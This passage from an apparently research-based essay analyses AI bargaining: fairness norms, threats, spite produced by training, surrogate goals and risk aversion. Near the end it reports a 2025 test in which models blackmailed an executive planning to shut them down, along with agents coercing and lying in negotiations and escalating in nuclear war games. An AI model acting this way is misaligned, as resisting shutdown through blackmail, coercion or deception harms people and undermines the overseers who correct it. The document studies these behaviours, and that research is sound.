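This lopsided result resembles what happens when Alice and Bob swap rules. The low score probably comes from pairs in which the worse-off agent takes coins it considers its due and the other agent punishes it for doing so. In the reverse pairing, the worse-off agent would claim less than its partner would allow. Stastny and colleagues did find that agents mistook moves based on another impartial norm for defection.

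They then built a more flexible agent that accepts either norm. If its partner seems to be following the other norm, it chooses again at random between the two, and it punishes only behavior that fits neither. Replacing one agent in the failing pair with a flexible one raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent they replaced.

However, others can exploit flexibility. If Alice accepts either rule and Bob accepts only Kalai-Smorodinsky, they will use his rule and she will get 61.8 instead of 66.7. That is far better than nothing, but agents that expect to meet flexible partners have a reason to be rigid.

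Flexibility also requires information that real agents may lack. The agents in the experiment knew each other's rewards, and the researchers had written the agents' list of acceptable norms by hand. Alice can recognize a claim of 38.2 as the Kalai-Smorodinsky share only if she knows how Bob values computing time. Otherwise, the claim may look like greed. Bob could also misreport his values to justify a larger claim.

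### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

One proposal for handling such disagreements is to commit to a fair demand and to refuse unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy. Suppose an agent considers 50 fair and its opponent demands 70. The agent accepts with a probability just below 5/7, or about 71%, so its opponent gets slightly less than 50 on average and gains nothing by being greedy. The agent itself averages about 21. Accepting every time would bring it 30, but would also reward the demand. (Refusing at one's own expense to deter a demand is close to making a threat.)

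Under the same policy, Alice and Bob would fail to agree about 7% of the time, instead of always. If Bob proposes his Kalai-Smorodinsky share, Alice can accept about 93% of the time, which is just low enough that he would have done slightly better by proposing the Nash solution.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes making concessions in steps. In his example, two agents who can make binding agreements play a prisoner's dilemma four times. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent thinks 12 points each is fair, while the other thinks it should get 13 and its partner 11.

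If the first agent accepts a deal that gives it 11 points and the other agent 13, it rewards others for having self-serving ideas of fairness. It can instead accept a deal that gives it 10 points and the other agent 11. The other agent then gets less than the 12 it would have had under the first agent's rule, so it doesn't benefit from its own idea of fairness. Both agents still get more than the 8 points they would each get from constant defection.

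Each agent can therefore list the deals it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later deal is worse for the other party, and may be even worse for the agent itself. Unless the two agents' ideas of fairness are very far apart, their lists should have a deal in common. Yudkowsky adds that an agent has to consider the other party's alternatives. Offering to buy half as many goods at an unfair price doesn't penalize a seller who can make the same deal with another buyer.

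A reader of the essay suggested giving each party what the other considers its fair share. Alice would get 61.8 units and Bob 33.3, and they would discard the remaining 4.9. Both would do better than under any deal in which each step down carries a penalty. But an agent's idea of fairness would then affect only what the other party gets, so an agent with even a little spite could cut the other's share without reducing its own. Yudkowsky's penalties prevent this, and they can be very small if the agents trust each other's reasoning.

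According to another comment on the essay, the penalties have to be larger when some agents are pushovers. Suppose 10% of agents always accept 30 and the rest follow the Fair Policy. Demanding 70 earns 70 from the pushovers and, say, 49 on average from the others, or 51.1 overall, which is still more than asking for 50 would earn. To remove the incentive, the others would have to accept no more than about 68% of the time, instead of 71%. If half of all agents were pushovers, the figure would fall to 43%. Accepting less often also means agents lose more when they honestly disagree about what is fair.

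### Why an agent might refuse to take part

DiGiovanni accepts that if both agents agreed to the procedure, stepwise concessions would avoid the worst conflicts without rewarding greed. But one of them might refuse. In DiGiovanni's example, an aligned AI called Friendly bargains with a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy declines the procedure because it is very confident that Friendly will back down and doesn't think a conflict would be especially bad. It also expects that if it agreed, Friendly would know that the worst conflict was ruled out and would demand more.

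Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part. To believe this promise, Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had declined, which is harder to verify than most commitments because that situation will never occur. DiGiovanni doubts that Clippy should be so confident, but notes that showing this would take a separate argument.

The Fair Policy works only if nearly all capable agents either adopt it or adapt their demands to those that do, but an opponent may already have committed to demanding more.

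These objections apply mainly to agents that expect others to give in, and much less to two agents that both want a fair deal but disagree about what is fair. Alice and Bob would both benefit from either procedure. DiGiovanni also thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. A safe Pareto improvement could also help, because it doesn't require the parties to share a norm.

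### How language models divide money

Current models often differ in how they divide money. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six language models play the ultimatum game for stakes from $10 to $10,000. People typically offer 40% to 50%. The models' average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. The average minimum share they would accept ranged from 0.2% for GPT-5 mini to 46.7% for Mistral 7B. GPT-5 mini's average offer was below every other model's average minimum, so it would probably do badly against them.

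The offers also depended on whom the model was playing for. Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of $10 when playing for itself, but advised a human to offer about 20%. A system with a settled idea of a fair share would presumably not vary its offers so much. When the models explained their offers, they mostly mentioned fairness as a way to get the other player to accept. If that is their real reason, their generosity reflects what they expect the responder to accept more than a fairness norm. However, Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations are not reliable evidence of how a model reached its offer.

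These models were mostly small or old, but stronger models differ too. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), Ríos, Manrique and colleagues ran leading models through three bargaining games, including an ultimatum game with several turns. Better general reasoning did not make the models behave more alike, and each settled into its own way of playing. Outcomes can also vary with the language of the prompt, as they did in *The Language of Bargaining*, which reports simulations of the same games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati.

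Asking a model about its preferences may make it seem more generous than it is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in the last round of several games with predictions based on separately elicited preferences. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted. Since no rounds followed, concern about the future can't explain the gap.

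### Where models' ideas of fairness come from

A language model could acquire a fairness norm during pretraining or post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer.

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) credits Bhattacharya and colleagues with showing that fairness emerges from pretraining. Their paper, *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), describes environments in which models play a one-shot ultimatum game and an open-ended bargaining game. Results from finished models alone could not show whether fairness comes from pretraining or post-training, because those models have been through both. Showing that requires comparing the same model before and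 after post-training.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of pretrained and post-trained models predicted about 10,000 decisions that people had made in bargaining and other multi-round games. The pretrained version predicted better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. In bargaining, however, the post-trained version did better more often in the first round (61 to 32), and the pretrained version did better more often from the second round on (82 to 4).

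Pretraining seems to teach models how people reciprocate and retaliate, while post-training pushes their predictions toward behavior that people approve of or textbooks recommend. But Shapira and colleagues tested only models' predictions about people, and a model can predict that people will punish low offers without punishing them itself.

Other evidence also suggests that post-training builds on what models learned in pretraining. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), pretrained models from seven families already distinguished kinds of moral language in ways that matched human labels, and post-training strengthened or weakened those distinctions but did not introduce them. Pretraining can also influence the reward models that score a language model's answers during RLHF. In one design tested in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026),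 differences inherited from the underlying models persisted after more than 630,000 preference comparisons, though large amounts of data reduced some of the biases in other cases.

Post-training may explain some of the more extreme generosity. Araujo and Uhlig conjecture that RLHF makes some models too polite to bargain well. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, suggest that sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever the model is talking to, may lead models to concede early and stick to even splits. No one has tested either explanation by varying the training feedback and seeing whether the offers change.

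Training a model to maximize its own payoff can make bargaining outcomes less symmetric. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues trained an agent to imitate people dividing books, hats and balls, then trained it further to earn as much as possible for itself. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* reports that this second stage destroyed the symmetry between the parties' outcomes.

Whether training for payoff teaches a model to make fair offers depends on how often responders refuse unfair ones. Suppose everyone accepts an offer of 50 out of 100, but only some accept 30. Offering 50 earns 50, while offering 30 earns 70 if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise. Offering 50 therefore earns more on average only if more than 2/7 of responders (about 29%) refuse 30. If fewer refuse, training will teach the model to offer 30, however fair it was at the start. If more refuse, the model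 will learn to make fair offers, but it may stop making them once it meets responders who accept less.

### What people want from a model that bargains for them

People's judgments offer developers some guidance. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate how appropriate each way of dividing £10 with a recipient who could not refuse would be. The person with the money either decided alone or delegated the decision to a language model. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, so their answers reflect what they thought others considered appropriate.

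Participants rated an even split most appropriate whether a person or a model was deciding. But they judged the model more harshly than a person for the same division in 8 of 11 cases, including the even split, and especially when the recipient got less than half. Nearly twice as many participants gave their highest rating to handing over the full £10 when a model was deciding as when a person was.

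In a second experiment with 1,505 people in the US, participants considered it no less appropriate for a model to reject an unfair offer on someone's behalf than for a person to do so. Developers therefore probably don't need to make their systems accept every offer in order to seem fair.

These ratings measure what onlookers consider appropriate, which may differ from what clients want from their own agents. Niszczota and Antoniou mention a similar gap with self-driving cars, where people approve of a car that would sacrifice its driver to save more lives but don't want to own one. The experiments also provide little evidence about Alice and Bob's case, because the parties had no known differences in how they valued the money. Someone who favors an even split of £10 might still support any of the three rules when one party can make better use of the resource.

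### Whether reflection would select one norm

Reflection could rule out some demands that nobody can defend impartially. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two players choosing between an outcome that pays them 15 and 10, respectively, and one that pays them 1 and 11. The second player prefers the second outcome, but no reasonable rule that ignores which player gets which payoff would choose it, because both the larger and the smaller payoff are higher in the first.

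Reflection might also count against rules that depend on comparing the parties' gains directly. A rule that maximizes the total would give Alice 99.75 of the 100 units. If we multiply Bob's values by ten, so that all 100 units are worth 100 to him too, the same rule gives her 75. Bob would make the same choices on either scale, so we can't tell from his behavior which is right. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions give the same answer on both scales. Equal division does too, because it doesn't depend on values, but it can be wasteful. If Alice wants only books and Bob wants only hats, giving each of them half the books and half the hats leaves both with half of what they could have had.

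Choosing between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky is harder, because each violates a principle that seems reasonable:

- Removing an option that nobody was going to choose should not change the agreement. Suppose a new regulation prevents Alice from getting more than 70 units. The Nash solution still gives her 66.7. But her maximum has fallen, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution now gives her 49.7 instead of 61.8. If she insists on Nash and Bob on Kalai-Smorodinsky, their claims total 117.
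- Improving the available options should not make anyone worse off. Suppose two parties can choose among deals that pay them 0 and 100, 75 and 75, or 100 and 0, or a lottery over these. The Nash solution gives each of them 75. If a deal that pays 100 and 70 becomes available, the Nash solution switches to it, and the second party loses 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would instead raise both parties from 75 to about 77.

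No rule can satisfy every principle. Nash proved that his solution is the only one that is efficient, impartial, unaffected by the scale of either party's values and unaffected by the removal of unchosen options. But Nash's solution can make someone worse off when the options improve, so any rule that avoids this must give up one of the other properties. Alice and Bob could understand this and still disagree about which principle to drop, particularly because Alice gets more under Nash and Bob gets more under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

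Reflection would still help an agent that had never considered the other rule. DiGiovanni thinks an agent could avoid such oversights by acting as a wiser version of its past self would have wanted. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss the principles behind each rule and choose among them together. Two agents might also decide that a procedure for handling disagreement matters more than which rule they use. Alice and Bob, for example, lose everything if they fail to agree, but have only 4.9 units at stake in the choice between their rules.

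### How likely a fairness norm is to become fixed

Impartial norms earn the same reward when the parties are in identical positions, as noted earlier. Their rewards can differ in unequal games, but rewarding the system for its own payoff will favor whichever norm earns it the most from its training partners. A developer can reward a particular norm directly, but this may not work. Stastny and colleagues trained some agents to maximize the total payoff in the simple game where two players had to choose the same option. Some of these agents learned to choose the equal payoffs instead, and the researchers discarded them.

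How much evidence can change a system's fair offers depends on why it makes them. If it offers half because it expects people to reject lower offers, as many of the explanations in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment suggest, it will offer less once it learns that people accept less than half. If it offers half because it considers that fair, the same experience won't change its offers. To tell which reason applies, a developer would need to see what the system offers when it knows that the other party will accept almost anything.

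An agent that cares about a norm has reason to keep it, but may still want to change how it deals with agents that hold a different one. For example, Alice can believe that 66.7 units is her fair share but still accept 61.8 most of the time. She gives up little by her own standard, as long as other agents don't learn to take advantage of her.

The principles behind the bargaining solutions provide an independent standard for rejecting some fairness norms, but not for choosing among the rest. AI systems may therefore agree that equals should split a resource evenly but, because of their training, disagree about what share is fair when one party needs the resource more or can do more with it.

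## Making and resisting threats

Bob might accept less than he considers fair because Alice has persuaded him, or because she has threatened to harm him if he refuses. How an agent deals with threats depends on three dispositions: how willing it is to make them, how willing it is to carry them out when the target refuses, and how often it refuses to give in to others' threats.

An agent can have one of these dispositions without the others. *The Commitment Races problem* mentions a toddler who told her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. She was willing to make the threat but could not have carried it out for long. Another agent might never start a dispute but always retaliate exactly as it promised. Training a model not to threaten anyone therefore does not determine how it will respond when someone threatens it.

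### When a threat pays

Suppose a threatener demands 30 units and always carries out its threat if the target refuses, which uses up 10 of its own units. If the target yields with probability y, the threatener gains 30y − 10(1 − y) on average, or 40y − 10, so it benefits from threatening only if the target yields more than 25% of the time. For example, it gains 10 units on average against a target that yields half the time, but loses 6 against one that yields a tenth of the time.

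A threatener can reduce its losses by bluffing. If it carries out only half of its threats, it loses an average of 5 per refusal, and the break-even point falls to about 14%. But targets that find out about the bluffing have less reason to yield.

Suppose the target of a threat would lose 30 by yielding and 40 if the threat were carried out. Once a threat has been made and is sure to be carried out if the target refuses, the target loses less by yielding. But an agent known for yielding will be threatened all the time and lose 30 in each encounter, while nobody has a reason to threaten an agent they know always refuses. Yielding slightly less than 25% of the time is enough to make threats unprofitable, much as the Fair Policy makes greedy demands unprofitable.

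This protection fails against a threatener that committed to its threat without looking at the target's policy. Let f be the share of potential threateners that have done so, and suppose that the rest look first. An agent that always refuses then loses 40f on average, and one that always yields loses 30. Refusing is better unless f is above 75%. If the threatened harm is 300 instead of 40, however, refusing is better only when f is below 10%. An agent that does well by refusing minor threats can therefore do badly if it applies the same policy to catastrophic ones.

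A threatener may have a reason not to check how its target will respond before committing, since commitment races reward agents that bind themselves early. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay argued that carrying out an unprofitable threat is not necessarily stupid, because the commitment may have looked worthwhile when the agent made it. The target can say it was not exploited, since the threatener gained nothing, but it still suffers the harm. The same commenter expected such commitments to be rare, because they would appeal mainly to agents with extreme values and little to lose.

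Threats are also fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why this might not carry over to AI systems. An AI could bind itself by altering its code, it might be harder to retaliate against, and it might care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to live among other powerful agents. In the later discussion, he pointed out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is still uncommon because governments suppress it. In the example above, a 20% chance of a 50-unit fine for making a threat would raise the break-even point from 25% to 50%. An AI that yields too easily may therefore be safe only while someone else punishes threats.

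### Telling a threat from a hard offer

An agent that refuses threats has to recognize them. Suppose a company that rents out computing power tells a customer to pay 30 more or lose access. This is a price increase if their contract has run out, but it looks like a threat if the contract has another year to run. The two cases differ in their baseline, the situation used to judge whether the customer would be worse off.

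One possible baseline is what the customer would have had if the two had never dealt with each other. A provider that deletes the customer's data leaves the customer worse off than this baseline, while one that merely walks away does not. But the baseline is hard to apply to parties with a long history. If the customer had never dealt with this provider, it might have signed with another one that it can't easily switch to now.

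Another baseline is what the customer is entitled to. That works when there is a clear contract, but otherwise the parties need a view of what is fair, and they may disagree about that too.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit suggested a test based on the speaker's interests instead. Announcing an act that would be worse for the listener is a threat if the act would also be worse for the speaker, and a warning if it wouldn't. A provider that refuses to lower its price is only giving a warning if it has other customers waiting. If it has none, it also loses by walking away, so the test counts its refusal as a threat, although many people would call it hard bargaining. In the Hard/Flexible game, playing Hard would always count as a threat, whether the fight means walking away or something much worse.

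An agent that defines threats too broadly turns down deals it should have taken. If it defines them too narrowly, others can present their threats as prices.

### Two AIs that punish bullying

Kokotajlo's example of two AIs that go to war over slightly different ideas of bullying depends on this problem. One of them treats any demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Suppose they are Alice and Bob from the previous section. Alice asks for 66.7 units, exactly her share under the Nash solution. Bob's rule gives her 61.8, so he considers her demand for 4.9 more units bullying and punishes her. Alice has done nothing wrong by her own rule, so she considers the punishment bullying and punishes him in return, even though neither set out to exploit anyone.

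Yudkowsky replied that commitment races occur only between agents that act like idiots when an opponent appears committed. He would in effect follow the Fair Policy from the previous section. If he considers $5 out of $10 fair and someone demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other party gains nothing by demanding it, however early they commit. He added that this doesn't lock him into a war with agents that want $6, since he doesn't want to harm them in return.

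Under this policy, Alice and Bob would occasionally fail to agree instead of going to war. The harm in Kokotajlo's example comes less from their different definitions than from their commitment to heavily punish even the smallest violation.

Kokotajlo largely agreed that rational agents would handle such cases well, but was not confident that the AIs people build would. Their designers might adopt a standard theory of rational choice, or the AIs might pick up ideas about how to behave early on, while they are still unwise. Another participant, who had worked on the problem since 2009, doubted that a good solution exists even in theory, because nobody knows how to turn Yudkowsky's answer in one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he had no derivation from first principles and was instead describing properties he thought a solution must have.

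Another objection was that the opponent can use the same tactic to change others' idea of fairness. If it punishes them more the further their idea is from its own, they have a reason to adopt its idea. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently smart agents to refuse to reward this. He may be right, but his policy doesn't help against an opponent that has already committed.

### How training could instill spite

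The threateners discussed so far are worse off if they carry out a threat. A spiteful agent isn't, because it values another agent's loss for its own sake. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a post from Center on Long-Term Risk, counts an agent as spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. That includes an agent that wants to harm whoever has wronged it, or members of a particular group. An agent that punishes only to deter future wrongs is not spiteful.

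Let r1 be an agent's own reward and r2 the other agent's reward. A spiteful agent acts as if it maximizes r1 − a·r2, where a is a positive number that measures how much it values the other's loss. Suppose a is 0.2 in the Hard/Flexible game. Playing Hard against a Flexible opponent is then worth 70 − 0.2 × 30, or 64. Playing Flexible is worth 40 against a Flexible opponent and 16 against a Hard one, and a fight is still worth 0. The agent now prefers Hard whenever p is below 0.6, up from 0.4. If a is above 3/7, it prefers Hard even when it is certain that Hard will lead to a fight.

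Spite also undermines deterrence. If carrying out a threat lowers the threatener's payoff by 10 and the target's by 40, an agent with an a of 0.25 loses nothing overall by carrying it out, because it values the target's loss at 10. Any chance that the target will yield then makes the threat worthwhile, and a reputation for refusing no longer protects the target.

Training can produce such an agent without anyone intending it. Suppose each of two agents can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce the other's by 5, and developers keep whichever ends up with more. An agent that does this gains 4 units relative to its rival. Selection on relative performance therefore favors agents that act as if to maximize r1 − a·r2, where r1 is the agent's own reward, r2 is its rival's, and a is positive, whatever goal they end up with.

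Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni illustrate this pressure with two AI systems, SmartVault1 and SmartVault2, that report to human overseers. The overseers repeatedly keep whichever system gets more reward. SmartVault1 might develop the goal of getting the overseers' approval, or of getting something that merely correlated with approval in training. In either case, it is more likely to be selected if it also reduces SmartVault2's chances of approval.

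Like any trait learned against training opponents, this matters for later bargaining only if it generalizes to new counterparts. SmartVault1 might learn only a few ways to spoil SmartVault2's reports, which would be useless against a new counterpart. The danger is that it learns a general habit of working out what the other party wants and then preventing it.

Competitions can create the same pressure. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld considers tournaments in which programs play each other and organizers reward the top-ranked programs. An entrant has a reason to hurt its opponents, even if doing so slightly lowers its own score, because they may fall below it in the ranking. This incentive usually weakens as the number of entrants grows, but if only two have a realistic chance of winning and can recognize each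 other, their games against each other are still effectively zero-sum.

Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group, and organizers rank it only within its own, so it never competes for rank with a program it can harm. This arrangement yields less information because each program meets about half as many opponents. It can also fail if outsiders combine the two rankings and give prestige to the overall winner. Developers who train several models together could use the same arrangement, though Oesterheld discusses only competitions.

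Rankings are not the only route to spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes three others:

- Spite can work as a commitment device. In a game like Chicken, opponents give way to an agent that doesn't mind a crash, so agents that don't mind crashes earn more.
- A model can learn it from people, who often retaliate even when it does them no good.
- A habit that was useful in training can generalize badly. Human vengefulness probably evolved as a deterrent, but people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

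Developers could try to reduce spite by rewarding absolute performance, filtering vengeful examples out of the training data, or replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills. They would also need tests that distinguish spite from sensible punishment, which don't yet exist. A less spiteful AI might get worse offers from rivals that no longer fear it. According to the post, this effect would probably be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have committed before finding out.

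### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal changes what a threat can destroy without changing how willing the agent is to yield. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives an example in which Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business. Bob could have his AI agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

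In the earlier example, the threatener still demands 30, loses 10 if it carries out its threat, and needs a target that yields more than 25% of the time. Only the harm of 40 disappears. A surrogate goal therefore doesn't reduce the number of threats. Its advantage over a policy of refusal is that it leaves the threatener no worse off, so the threatener has no reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't need to estimate how likely Alice is to make a threat.

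The surrogate goal works only if Alice believes that the agent cares about the burned money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, because both threats work equally well. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to yield to threats against his business. But if Alice still ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, he would have changed how his agent responds to real threats without any benefit.

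Oesterheld and Riché's team tried to give language models such a goal in four ways:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, taught the model to answer threats to burn money as it would answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a message contained a surrogate threat, had it translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the translation. Each step took place in a separate conversation.
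- A variant of that procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumors about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and measured how closely a model's chance of giving in to the surrogate threat matched its original chance of giving in to the ordinary one.

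Fine-tuning produced the closest match, and the three-step procedure was nearly as close. The simple prompt did much worse and changed how models responded to ordinary threats. GPT-3.5 refused to translate threats so often that the three-step procedure gave results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A model with a surrogate goal should not become more protective of banknotes in general. To check this, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody is making a threat. Under the three-step procedure, the chance that a model would act to save the money shifted by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. Fine-tuning shifted it by about 9 points. The simple prompt shifted it by slightly over 5 points when models could reason first and by more than 10 when they could not. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently because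 the model refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's. Overall, the researchers favor the three-step procedure.

The models are old (fine-tuned in April 2024) and could only give in or refuse. Real targets have other options. For example, a business owner might answer negative advertisements with positive ones, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiments also did not test whether another agent would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threats.

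The design of the three-step procedure points to a weakness of surrogate goals. The researchers kept the final step separate partly because they worried that a model would be less inclined to give in if it knew that the threat was a surrogate and that no real harm would follow. A more capable agent might well notice that a threat is a surrogate. To keep the goal, it would have to understand why caring about burned money protects its client, and go on caring even when ignoring the threat would not harm the client.

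### What current models do

Models' responses to threats were erratic even before the researchers gave them a surrogate goal. In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as one to bake pineapple pizzas, as to real ones. The researchers had to rewrite the prompts to get varied and sensible behavior, so the main results show little about what the models would have done without that prompting.

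*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested threats between more recent models in a scheduling task, where pairs of agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. An agent told to coerce the other got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when told to negotiate fairly. But 44.7% of the coercive runs ended without a meeting, which was worse for both users. The 44.7% figure is an upper bound, because these negotiations had a limit of 8 turns instead of the usual 12.

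Most of the failures involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. It tended to offer a compromise instead of conceding, and the coercing agent tended to hold out for more. Lying worked better than coercion. It won the preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, and only 13.4% ended in no deal. A model that resists threats may therefore still be easy to deceive.

Models also differ in whether they will threaten at all. Across all the environments in which Smith and colleagues instructed agents to influence others, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together made threats in only 21 of 4,461 runs, 17 of them by Opus. All 21 were threats of a negative review or report about the other agent, made in the scheduling task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run when told to coerce an agent that was reviewing their work. These results show which models will threaten when instructed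 to, but not how often a model would choose to do so by itself.

Some models have made threats under pressure. In 2025, Anthropic placed each model in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut the model down and the model knew about his affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him 96% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 95% and GPT-4.1 80%. The later Claude models' reluctance may reflect better training or lower stakes, since a model arranging a meeting has much less to lose than one facing deletion.

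In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would do, so it could make a threat without carrying it out. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Conflict escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they announced.

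GPT-5.2 seemed passive and lost every game without a deadline, but when there was one it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons and won 75% of its games. A developer who tested it only without a deadline would have misjudged it badly. However, the models in Payne's study were playing a war game, and their training text contains many stories of leaders who refuse to back down.

### Which dispositions reflection would revise

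Reflection could easily change an agent's willingness to make threats. A selfish agent that finds that targets give in less than a quarter of the time should stop making threats like the one in the example. If they give in more often, it has no selfish reason to stop, but its overseers may object on behalf of the people it threatens. The agent and its overseers would then disagree because they use different standards, without either having made a mistake in reasoning.

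Whether an agent should carry out a threat, or refuse to give in to one, depends on when one evaluates the choice. After a target has refused, spending 10 to harm it gains the threatener nothing unless others are watching, so a CDT agent that is free to choose will not carry out the threat. An updateless agent will carry it out if a policy of doing so looked best beforehand. The two agents differ in the same way over whether to give in to a threat that is certain to be carried out.

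In a story by Parfit, two people share a desert island, and one forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow it up. The victim makes himself into someone who always ignores threats and lets the other man know, which ends his slavery. One day the other man forgets this and demands a coconut on pain of death. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the victim to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it in this case. An updateless agent would reply that a policy of refusing can free the victim only if it also applies when refusing is fatal.

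An AI that bargains for people also has to consider who would be harmed if a threat were carried out. A policy of always refusing to give in might serve a company well over many disputes but be unacceptable to a client whose family is the target of the one threat that someone carries out. Overseers might reasonably want an AI to refuse small threats itself and consult them about large ones. But a threatener who knew this would have a reason to make large threats.

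### How likely these dispositions are to become fixed

Training reward strongly affects an agent's willingness to make threats, because threats that work bring an immediate gain. An agent learns to threaten training partners that often yield, and learns to stop if they refuse often enough. But reward may have no effect on how severely an agent punishes. Suppose two agents cooperate throughout training because each would respond to a single betrayal by punishing the other forever. Neither ever carries out the punishment, so training never penalizes its severity, and a developer would see only that the agents cooperate.

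An agent can learn from experience how often others yield to threats, but it gets less evidence about its own policy of refusing them when that policy works. If the policy deters everyone who checks it before making a threat, the agent may meet no threats for years and learn nothing about how many threateners would ignore the policy. Evidence also doesn't correct spite, because spite isn't a belief. A spiteful agent may learn exactly how much its revenge harms both sides and still consider it worth it.

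A spiteful agent would want to stay spiteful, because agents generally try to preserve their preferences. An agent that makes threats only because they get it what it wants has no such reason to keep making them. An agent that refuses to give in to threats has reason to keep that policy as long as others can see it and respond to it, but also to make exceptions for threateners that can't be deterred. If it makes these exceptions openly, more threateners may try to seem impossible to deter.

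Some threats can be judged by a fairly independent standard, because carrying them out leaves both parties worse off by any measure that doesn't count the other's loss as a gain. No such standard determines when an agent should refuse to give in to a threat. That depends on the agent's decision theory, on how many threateners have committed to their threats without first checking how the target would respond, and on the baseline used to distinguish a threat from a price. Spite and excessive punishment are therefore the traits most likely to become fixed during training, and they can persist without ever appearing in a test. An agent's readiness to make threats for profit, however, should change with the partners it meets.

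## Risk attitudes

The target of a threat may know exactly how likely the other party is to carry it out, but must still decide whether to take the risk. Two agents with the same beliefs and the same idea of a fair share can decide differently because one is more risk-averse.

### What risk aversion in resources means

An agent is risk-averse in resources, such as money or computing time, if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with a higher average because each extra unit matters less to it the more it has. Such an agent might take $40 over a coin flip for $100, even though the flip pays $50 on average.

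Much of the recent work on training this trait into AI systems aims for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). An agent with CARA gives wealth w the utility

u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw),

where a is a positive number that sets how averse the agent is. Utility is 0 when the agent has nothing, and it approaches 1 as the agent grows richer but never reaches it.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) gives an example with a = 0.01 per dollar. Winning $100 has a utility of 0.63 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, so a coin flip between them has an average utility of about 0.32. A sure $38 has the same utility, so the agent would choose the coin flip over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39.

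The aversion is "constant" because it doesn't depend on how much the agent already has. A CARA agent values the flip at $38 whether it owns $1 or $1 million. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth values the flip at $25 if it has nothing and at almost $50 if it has $10,000.

### How risk aversion changes bargaining

Suppose an agent in the Hard/Flexible game values units at their square root. Playing Hard is worth √70 (8.37) if the other agent plays Flexible, and nothing otherwise. Playing Flexible is worth √50 (7.07) if the other agent plays Flexible and √30 (5.48) if it plays Hard. Hard is the better choice only when p, the probability that the other agent plays Hard, is below about 0.19, compared with 0.4 for a risk-neutral agent.

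Two agents that both put p at 0.3 fight if they are risk-neutral but split the units evenly if they have square-root utility. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent plays Hard 19% of the time with square-root utility, down from 40% with risk neutrality. Fights fall from 16% of encounters to less than 4%, and each agent's average rises from 42 units to 48.

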